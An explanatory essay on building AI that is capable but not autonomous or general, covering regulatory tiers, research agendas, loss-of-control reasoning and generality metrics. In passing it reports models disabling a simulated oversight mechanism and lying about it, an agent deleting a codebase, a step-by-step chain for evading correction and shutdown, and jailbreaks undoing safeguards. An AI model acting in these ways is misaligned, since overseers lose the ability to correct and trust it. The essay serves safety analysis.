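# Building and certifying capable AI systems that lack autonomy or generality

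## Three properties and the proposal to leave one out

AI systems differ in autonomy (how much they do without people), generality (how many kinds of task they can handle) and capability (how well they handle them). Some writers call capability "intelligence". One proposal for safer AI is to build systems that are highly capable but weak in autonomy or generality. Its supporters think that people are most likely to lose control of a system when all three properties are high, and that most of the benefits of AI don't require all three.

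Existing machines show that a system can have some of the three properties without the others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, beats any human at that task and does nothing else. It returns a structure, and the scientist who asked for it decides what to do with it. A robotic lawn mower works unattended for hours, but it has one simple job. A self-driving car that drove better than every human would be autonomous and capable, but only at driving. A chatbot can explain a tax rule, translate a poem and find the bug in a program, but it leaves the user to act on the answer. A coding agent comes closest to having all three properties. It reads a company's files, edits them, runs the tests and repeats this until they pass, and its language model is as broad as a chatbot's.

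### Why the combination matters

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) bases an argument about danger on this picture. Aguirre, a physicist, dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), usually taken to mean human-level AI, because humans differ too much in any one skill for there to be a single human level, and a machine is bound to be far above people in some skills while still below them in others. He prefers to read the initials as Autonomous General Intelligence. His diagram has three overlapping circles, one for each property, with AGI where all three overlap. For now only humans have all three properties, and he expects that a machine that also had them could replace people wholesale.

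The danger of combining the three properties in the diagram starts with unpredictability. A chess program may play a move that nobody foresaw, but it will go on playing chess. With a general system, even the range of things it can do is hard to predict. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 to produce text accurately, and the model picked up skills that its trainers neither predicted nor intended, because text records people doing many different tasks and a model has to learn something of those tasks to predict the text well. A narrow training objective therefore does not guarantee a narrow system. If a person reads each output and decides what to do next, they may stop unforeseen behaviour from going further, but an autonomous system acts without that check. The more capable the system is, the more can happen before anyone can step in, and Aguirre thinks that a system well beyond human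 ability would not be controllable at all.

On this reasoning, leaving out any one of the three properties is a sufficient safeguard. A narrow system operates only within its domain, a passive one gives advice that somebody must then act on, and people can outmatch a weak one. The premise is open to dispute, and Aguirre himself makes an exception for expert virology systems, which he says should probably face stricter rules even if they are narrow and passive.

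He would use the diagram to set developers' legal liability. Developers of systems that are high on all three properties would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. They could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system is "weak" (roughly, below human experts at its intended tasks), "narrow" (specifically designed and trained for a fixed and limited set of tasks) or "passive". The last definition is the most demanding, because it requires a system to have very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification".

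Aguirre says that systems with two of the properties will still take major efforts to manage, and that being a tool does not make something safe, giving a chainsaw as an example. In a note, he also concedes that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This concern applies to capable general chatbots, the most familiar kind of AI.

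### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

A month before the essay came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre helped to found, had published a regulatory scheme on the same lines. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) counts how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree, and asks for more assurance as the count goes up. Everything then depends on what "strong" means:

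- Strong autonomy is the ability to carry out tasks of many steps, or complex actions in the real world, with no significant human oversight. Autonomous vehicles, robots and financial trading bots have it. GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.
- Strong generality means a wide scope of application, success at tasks that the developers did not specifically train for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. The examples are GPT-4 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that masters many different games. AlphaFold, autonomous vehicles and image generators fall short.
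- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify. GPT-4 and Siri do not.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Qualitative guarantee: national authorities audit the system, and testers try to make it misbehave, both with and without access to its internals |
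| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Quantitative guarantee: authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | Formal guarantee: authorities certify a formal verification that the system meets its specifications, including controllability, cybersecurity, resistance to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
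| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibition, until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same prohibition |

The guarantees are of three kinds. An audit provides the judgement of people who have looked hard for faults. A quantitative guarantee puts a number on the risk. The institute models this on nuclear power, where US regulators approve a plant only if the company's study puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof, which for RT3 must include proof that the system will never resist being turned off. Nobody can currently prove that about a leading AI model, so for now RT3 works much like a ban. RT4 is an outright ban based on computing power, a rough stand-in for capability that regulators can measure. Its training limit is about fifty times the computing power that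 Aguirre estimates was used to train GPT-4.

The institute places AlphaFold in RT1 because it has one strong property. GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, is also in RT1 because it was very general but inaccurate and poor at reasoning. The o3 model is in RT2 because it was both general and expert. The institute also redefined the older phrase "Tool AI" as AI that people can control with a level of assurance that matches its tier. Taken literally, this definition doesn't require a tool to lack any of the three properties, so an RT3 system with the required proof would count as Tool AI.

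Counting properties treats every pair alike, so the superhuman self-driving car and o3 end up in the same tier. But the car lacks generality, and adding it would mean building a very different model, while o3 lacked only autonomy, much of which other software can supply. Aguirre seems to have seen the problem. In his essay, he reprints the tiers with a wider definition of strong autonomy that includes any system that "can easily be made to perform" tasks of many steps. He also notes that programmers can turn language models into agents by wrapping software around them, and gives a 90% chance that human-level agency will come from combining existing methods in this way. Under the wider definition, it is hard to see how o3 stays in RT2. He relaxed RT3 as well, replacing formal verification with a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence) that bounds the risk.

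### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reprints the three-circle diagram and credits Aguirre's essay. Its contributors judged AlphaFold and the lawn mower easy to control. They thought the future self-driving car would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because of its low generality, and that systems with all three properties would be the hardest to align or control.

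This support is weaker than it looks. Max Tegmark, another founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate the writing in Singapore and had also commented on Aguirre's draft. The document adds three examples and the agreement of a large group, but no experiments.

It did turn the diagram into a research agenda, with one direction for each property: "minimally-agentic" systems that lack autonomy, "de-generalised" systems that lack risky knowledge and behaviours, and "intelligence-bounded" systems with limited capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, keeps the diagram and the three directions but changes the content of two of them.

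For autonomy, the 2025 aim was to train systems that lack it. The 2026 text is about sandboxing, which means confining an agent so that it can affect only a limited part of the world. As an example of what can go wrong without sandboxing, the contributors cite an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. For generality, the 2025 list included ways to confine a system to one domain. The 2026 text discusses unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge, such as knowledge of biological hazards. This is much less ambitious, because a model without knowledge of virology can still write contracts and software, so it is not narrow. For capability, the direction amounts to matching the system to the job, since many people use chatbots for simple facts, summaries and brainstorming, which don't require the strongest model available. The contributors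 add that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

### Models, systems and changes to them

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the network scores well on its training task. The resulting program is the model. The system is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, content filters and interface. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is therefore part of the system but not the model, and a statement can be true of only one of the two.

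Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data than the first round. It changes the model's weights, which changes what the model can do and tends to do. Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop for taking one step after another, without changing its weights. It accounts for most of the difference between a coding agent and a chatbot.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, fine-tune it, or put it into any scaffolding, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

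### Three ways to lack a property

When a developer says that a system "lacks autonomy" or "lacks generality", the claim can mean that the system cannot do the thing, that it is not disposed to do it, or that it has no permission or connection to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses a similar division for loss of control. It distinguishes a system's capabilities, its propensities, and its deployment environment, which includes its access to the internet, cloud computing and outside software. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers to consider a model's propensities and "affordances" (roughly, what its surroundings let it do) as well as its capabilities. Both documents classify sources of risk, but the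 same division can be used to classify what a system lacks.

Inability is the most solid of the three. AlphaFold cannot draft a contract, whatever the prompt. Early chatbots could not complete a long task alone because, as Aguirre calculates, each step of a 20-step task must be about 97% reliable for the whole task to succeed half the time. He thought most general systems were passive partly by design but largely because they were not good enough to act on their own. That kind of inability ends when the next model is better. Fine-tuning can also end it by teaching the missing skill, as can a tool or a second model that supplies it. The effort needed to overcome an inability varies a great deal. For biological hazards, the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* reports that keeping the material out of the original training data holds up far better against later fine-tuning than trying to remove the knowledge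 afterwards.

A system may instead be able to do something but normally not do it. Examples include a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents, an assistant trained to ask before every step, and a general model instructed to talk only about refunds. A well-chosen prompt can undo such a disposition without any training. One large competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI products. Fine-tuning can also undo it, and sometimes a change of setting is enough. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* notes that language models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots.

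In the remaining case, a property is absent because of limits outside the model. A chatbot with no tools cannot send an email, however well it could write one. A broad model becomes a narrow system if a hospital uses it to read X-rays through an interface that accepts only images and returns one of ten labels. Someone can remove these limits without retraining or tricking the model, by connecting a tool, granting internet access or dropping an approval step. A flaw in the limits has the same effect. Deployers also have reasons to loosen them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that restricting permissions and access can be costly and slow while competitors move ahead.

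With open weights, limits of this last kind bind only those who choose to keep them, and dispositions are not much harder to remove. Aguirre wants regulators to assume that if people can remove a guardrail from a widely available model, they will. The remaining safeguard is inability, and its strength depends on how much fine-tuning or extra software is needed to overcome it.

The tiers do not specify which kind of absence counts. The Future of Life Institute defines strong autonomy by what a system is "able" to do, which sounds like a test of ability. But if a capable agent is in a sandbox, the result depends on whether the regulator examines the whole system or only the model. The system, including the sandbox, cannot act on the world by itself, but the model could as soon as someone gave it access outside the sandbox.

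## Which risks this removes and which it leaves

Leaving out autonomy or generality is worth the trouble only if danger is concentrated in systems that combine autonomy, generality and capability. That claim holds up fairly well for harm from a system that works against the people trying to correct it, but much less well for deliberate misuse of an obedient system and for accidents in settings where a simple mistake can do serious harm.

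### Why losing control seems to take all three

Suppose that a system has picked up a goal its developers did not intend. This already happens in small ways. In one experiment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Nobody lost control of anything, because the researchers could stop the program whenever they liked. For a fault like this to end in a lasting loss of control, several more things have to happen:

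1. The system keeps pursuing the goal when people try to stop it. This doesn't require a wish to survive. Running for longer and having more resources help with many goals, so a system that plans well may find that avoiding correction is a useful step.
2. It gets past the people watching it. For that it has to recognise when they are testing it, hide what it is doing and give a believable false account. This takes competence.
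3. It overcomes obstacles of very different kinds. Engineers can revoke its passwords, a cloud company can close its account and a bank can refuse its payments. A system that programs brilliantly but cannot get through an identity check will stop there. This takes breadth.
4. It carries on for a long time without asking permission, since every request gives somebody the chance to refuse. This takes autonomy.

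Researchers have observed parts of this sequence in laboratory tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models with a goal to achieve "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. They also report 2025 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which two models did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly at the other tasks they would need to copy themselves. In February 2026 they judged that no system could combine all the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. At that time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so their limited ability to work for long periods protects people less than it did.

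The step that requires breadth is the easiest to dispute. A computer worm only spreads, yet it can be very hard to remove. A narrow system with superhuman hacking skills might be much harder to remove, although people would at least know what kind of behaviour to expect from it.

Some of the agreement about generality also comes from how people define loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions and found no consensus. One, from a RAND report on emergency preparedness, covers only failures to constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI". By that definition, a narrow system cannot cause loss of control, however much damage it does. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much wider definition that includes any AI system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

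### Multiplying or averaging the properties

If every step in the sequence is necessary, the probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. One very small factor therefore makes the product small. Supporters of leaving out a property are in effect relying on this.

Risk can be modelled by scoring autonomy (*A*), generality (*G*) and capability (*C*) from 0 to 1. One simple model multiplies the scores, *A* × *G* × *C*, and another averages them, (*A* + *G* + *C*) / 3. The numbers below are only an illustration, because nobody has a validated scale for any of the three or a way to turn the result into a probability of disaster.

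| Scores | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All three at 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Two at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| One at 0.9, two at 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| All three at 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Lowering one score from 0.9 to 0.1 removes almost nine tenths of the risk if the scores are multiplied, but less than a third if they are averaged. In the second case, a regulator who approved the system would be making a serious mistake.

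The two models make different predictions. Under multiplication, restricting autonomy lowers the risk score by 0.65 when the other two properties are high, but by only 0.008 when they are low. Under averaging, it lowers the score by about 0.27 in both cases. An experimenter could test this by running strong and weak AI systems in a sandbox, with wide and narrow sets of skills, with and without human approval of each step, and counting how often they defeat a monitor or a shutdown command. If approval made a difference mainly for the strong, broad systems, that would favour multiplication.

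Records of real incidents would also help, as long as the analyst adjusted for how many systems of each type are in use. If systems with only one or two of the properties regularly caused serious harm, that would count against multiplication. No such record exists for severe loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand well how capabilities interact.

There may be no single right formula for combining a system's properties into an estimate of risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of failure modes, examines five dimensions of a system: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a catastrophe does not have to involve all five. Generality is not one of the five, though they discuss it elsewhere. They object to multiplying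 the dimensions together because a zero in any one makes the result zero, and whoever uses the formula has to justify that for the particular route to harm. For example, a single action can have lasting effects even if the system does not persist, and a system with no tools can still affect the world through people who act on its advice.

They therefore write a separate function for each route. For a system that acts against its developers' intentions, risk depends on all five dimensions, how far its behaviour diverges from those intentions, and how weak the safeguards are. For misuse, their simplified function includes capability, access, the weakness of the safeguards and the severity of the misuse. It omits autonomy because the user supplies the plan and the persistence. They add that leaving a variable out of a simplified function doesn't prove it irrelevant, and an autonomous system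 could make a malicious user more effective.

To allow for interactions, they also offer a formula between the two simple models:

ρ = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ)

Here ρ is the risk score for one route, each *z* is a property, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The single terms add risk from each property by itself, as in averaging, and the paired terms add more when two properties are high together, as in multiplication. Sienicki and Sienicki have not estimated any of the coefficients, so the formula shows what would have to be measured but does not support either side.

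### Narrow models that design harmful things

The best-known counterexample comes from drug discovery. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland asked a small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how someone might misuse its technology. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's researchers had never thought about this. They took software that normally penalises toxic molecules and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent and new structures that appeared to be even more toxic.

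Nobody made any of the molecules, and a predicted poison may turn out to be harmless or impossible to produce. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, not that the particular molecules were toxic. That ease still weakens the premise, because the software was equally narrow before and after the change, took no action in the world, and remained under its users' full control. Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, it would probably be classed with AlphaFold as a system with one strong property.

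Biological design tools have since made the problem larger. In May 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues matched categories of risky laboratory research to things that AI models might soon do, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. Researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples, the design of virus variants that evade immunity. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test for such capabilities instead of checking models against lists of known pathogens, because a list cannot include an organism that does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues report that later in 2025 researchers used a biological AI model to generate from scratch a substantially modified virus that infects bacteria, not people.

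RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading biological tools. They rated 13 "red", meaning high concern, and 15 "amber", meaning that each needs a closer look, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open source, which works out at eight of the 13. Bengio and colleagues cite a separate survey of 375 biological tools, in which only 3% had any safeguards.

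How much danger this adds depends on who uses the tool. At a January meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several experts said that general language models spread relevant knowledge to more people, while others stressed that specialised tools may let sophisticated groups do more than they otherwise could. Turning a design into a weapon still takes much more work, and somebody without a laboratory may have no use for the design. The people best able to use a dangerous narrow tool are also the hardest to stop by restricting it. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2026 paper on models that design molecules, notes that state-level groups may be able to rebuild the missing datasets and models themselves.

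These tools are narrow compared with a chatbot, but some are broad within biology. General agents can now operate them, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) discusses. The counterexample doesn't depend on agents, because a trained chemist could misuse the 2022 software without one.

### General models that only give advice

A chatbot with no tools can also contribute to a catastrophe if its user is determined enough. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of domain experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. In a later trial by Anthropic, people with access to a model without the relevant safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet on tasks that were stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small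 and used older models.

None of this shows that a chatbot can enable a beginner to make a weapon. Equipment, regulated materials and practical skill remain serious obstacles, and researchers cannot legally or safely run tests with real weapons. Still, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Their concern was what people might do with the model's help, not that the model would act alone. Giving users more control would make this risk worse, because a model that follows instructions perfectly is the most useful to a malicious user.

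### Narrow systems in critical places

Narrow systems can still cause serious accidents. Consider a program that only balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, minute by minute, without human approval. It has no general intelligence and no hidden goal, but it could misread an unusual pattern and cut off a region. Communications may then fail, repair crews may be unable to coordinate, and the delay may make the blackout worse. Whether backup systems and human operators stop the failure from spreading depends much more on the grid than on how general the program is.

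Stix and colleagues call failures of this kind "pure malfunctions" and argue that they would still happen occasionally even if researchers learned how to give AI the right goals. They advise deployers to look first at where a system works, what it can affect and what permissions it has, and to ask how a failure could spread to connected systems. They also distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. A narrow grid controller could plausibly cause bounded loss of control, but it is much harder to see how it could cause the strict kind, because it could not adapt as people worked to replace it.

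Self-driving cars, which the *Singapore Consensus* used as a reassuring example, have the same weakness. Even if they never escape human control, a faulty software update could make many thousands of them run red lights on the same morning.

### Aguirre's reply

Aguirre does not deny this. In "Engineering the future", the chapter on alternatives to AGI in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Both can kill, but only the tiger has behaviour of its own to control. He thinks the least problematic systems are those with only one strong property, such as an auction-bidding bot or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

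He then lists the risks that remain once AGI is ruled out. Criminals could get cheap expert help from AI, comparable to having a loyal team of chemists. Machines that impersonate people could flood public life with scams and propaganda. Many workers could lose their income, companies could use personalised persuasion to capture attention, and power could concentrate in the few firms or governments that own the best tools. He proposes mostly legal and social remedies, including liability, limits on what developers may release publicly, and some form of basic income.

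The reply narrows the premise to the risk of losing control, which may well be concentrated in systems that combine all three properties, though total risk is not. In 2025, Aguirre thought tools were probably manageable, at least while they stayed comparable in power to the best systems of that time, and the best systems are now far stronger. Greater capability alone can make a persuasive or scientifically expert tool more harmful, so limiting autonomy or generality does not make further gains in capability harmless.

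### What a certificate of absence could support

A certificate that a system lacks autonomy could support the claim that the system, as examined, will not carry out a long plan by itself while people try to stop it. Serious harm would then require a person's decision. The certificate could not show that this person means well or reads the output carefully.

Proof that a system is narrow supports the claim that it cannot improvise ways around obstacles outside its domain. This would remove one step from the argument that people could lose control of AI. Narrowness does not prevent people from misusing the system inside its domain. A failure there can also spread through whatever the system is connected to, so someone certifying a power grid controller would have to examine the grid as well.

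When a general model lacks one dangerous body of knowledge, a certifier can support a claim about misuse. The certifier might establish, for example, that the model gives a novice little help with biological weapons beyond what the internet already provides. The model might still be able to deceive its overseers or attack a computer network, and its missing knowledge would be poor protection against a government with its own scientists.

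Aguirre wants a guarantee of control to include the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Nobody yet offers this for biological tools. RAND plans a calculator that will estimate risk from the tool characteristics and release plans that developers enter, but it has said the calculator will not function as a safety certificate.

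## Measuring generality and narrowness

Anyone who certifies that a system is narrow needs to measure how many kinds of task it can do. Researchers have proposed several measures of generality, from short lists of levels to formulas that turn thousands of test results into a few numbers. Most began as ways to track progress towards AGI, so their designers wanted to know when a system had become broad. Certifiers have the harder task of establishing that a system has stayed narrow.

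### Sorting systems into levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper from Google DeepMind, classifies systems by depth and breadth. Depth has six levels, from no AI to superhuman, and most are defined by comparison with people who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. Breadth has two values. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general ones handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as "emerging" general AI, the lowest level above no AI, because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. It rated the grammar checker Grammarly as an expert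 narrow system.

The scheme requires a minimum level on "most" cognitive tasks but doesn't list the tasks. Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard benchmark, meaning an agreed set of test tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between human percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that benchmark selection and certification remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. The words "clearly scoped" would also be a problem for a certifier, because they could describe a system's abilities or only its job. For example, a shop might use a general model to handle refunds, which is a clearly scoped job. Morris and colleagues would presumably still call that model general, because they want to judge systems by their potential rather than by how people deploy them.

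Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide breadth more finely. Above a zero level for systems that can do nothing, they have five degrees:

| Degree | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A family of related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
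| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 | All of them | None |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of G.1 includes whether the skill transfers to neighbouring tasks, which a certifier would want to know. But they classified their examples from descriptions rather than tests, and they say researchers still have to work out how to measure the degrees consistently. They also warn that a system's profile can change when somebody adds tools or deploys it differently.

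### Scoring ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems by percentage instead of level. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human ability tests. The list has ten domains, each worth ten points and divided into smaller parts. Reasoning, for example, consists of deduction, induction, planning, understanding other people's mental states, and working out unstated rules from feedback. The method specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so assessors can mark a system by hand with the best tests available.

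| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's "jagged" because it has full marks for mathematics and none for retaining new information. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of the time were narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at some specific tasks. The scores date from October 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition lists only these two models, so the 57% doesn't show how general the best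 systems are now.

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with a different list of ten faculties. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them (problem solving and social cognition). Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and controlling impulses. Assessors would give private tests that the system cannot have seen in training to both the system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions. The system would get a percentile for each faculty but no overall score.

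The choice of comparison group greatly affects rank. Most adults know little organic chemistry, so a mediocre chemistry student would rank near the top of Burnell's sample but near the bottom among the skilled adults that Morris and colleagues use.

Burnell and colleagues profiled three hypothetical systems and did not score any real ones. They say that existing tests leave large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

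### Averaging an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues add up their domain scores, which lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential. Fourati's alternative is the generalised mean:

*M*ₚ = (average of *s*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Each *s*ᵢ is the score in one domain, and *p* controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. With *p* = 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, the worst scores count for more. At *p* = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

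| Scores in ten domains | *p* = 1 (arithmetic) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 (geometric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all ten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in five, 0 in five | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 in nine, 0 in one | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1 in one, 0 in nine | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is 0.5 both for a system that scores 0.5 in every domain and for one that scores 1 in half the domains and 0 in the rest. The geometric mean separates these two systems, but a 0 in any domain makes it zero, so a system with one gap gets the same result as a system with only one skill.

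Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5, starting from an arithmetic mean of 58%, one point above the total in the table of domain scores. The score fell to 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0, and approximately zero at *p* = −0.5 and *p* = −1. Fourati's headline figure of 24% is the average of *M*ₚ from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. The same averaging lowered GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%.

Most of GPT-5's drop comes from one domain, long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, but Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with one millionth, which gave 16%. Using one thousandth would have given about 31%, so the figure depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. If the memory score rose from 0 to 30%, as Fourati simulates, the arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

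Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence because percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. The stronger argument is that abilities depend on one another. An assistant that forgets everything overnight will do badly at many jobs, even if it is very good at mathematics.

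As the bottom two rows of the worked example show, a low score on a strict average might come from a highly capable generalist with one defect that someone could repair. The individual domain scores are much more useful to a certifier than any average of them.

### Separating breadth from ability

Averages over domains also depend on how people divide tasks into domains. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, avoid this by arranging tasks according to difficulty. They call a system fully general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. Let *h* be difficulty and ψ(*h*) the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system gets right. Then:

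- Capability is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*
- The moment gives more weight to successes on harder tasks: *M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*
- Spread is *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)
- Generality is Γ = 1/*S*

Suppose there are ten domains, each with tasks evenly distributed from difficulty 0 to 10. An all-rounder solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5, its moment is 12.5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. A specialist solves everything in five domains and nothing in the other five, so it solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but its moment is 25, its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. The formula can be used to identify the specialist even without domain labels, because a system that solves very hard tasks but fails easy ones must lack some ability.

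Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on a test of completing letter series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved hard series that followed such progressions but failed easy ones that followed other patterns. In a separate maze test with 496 people, the correlation between capability and generality (rescaled to allow for the range of difficulty) was only 0.03, which supports treating them as separate quantities.

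Under this metric, a system that is perfect up to difficulty 2 and another that is perfect up to difficulty 5 both have infinite generality, although the second can do far more. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out this odd consequence for an earlier version of the metric. Capability and generality therefore have to be reported together.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for a certifier. A program that can only solve mazes could get infinite generality on a test that contains only mazes. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence, and defines generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This definition has the same problem, because whoever picks the distribution has a large influence on the result.

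### Predicting failure from what a task demands

Ordering mazes by difficulty is fairly easy, but it is much less clear how to place a contract dispute and a chemistry problem on the same scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales instead of one. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for large branches of knowledge. The other two cover tasks that are hard because they are unusual or long. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. A puzzle about what somebody falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

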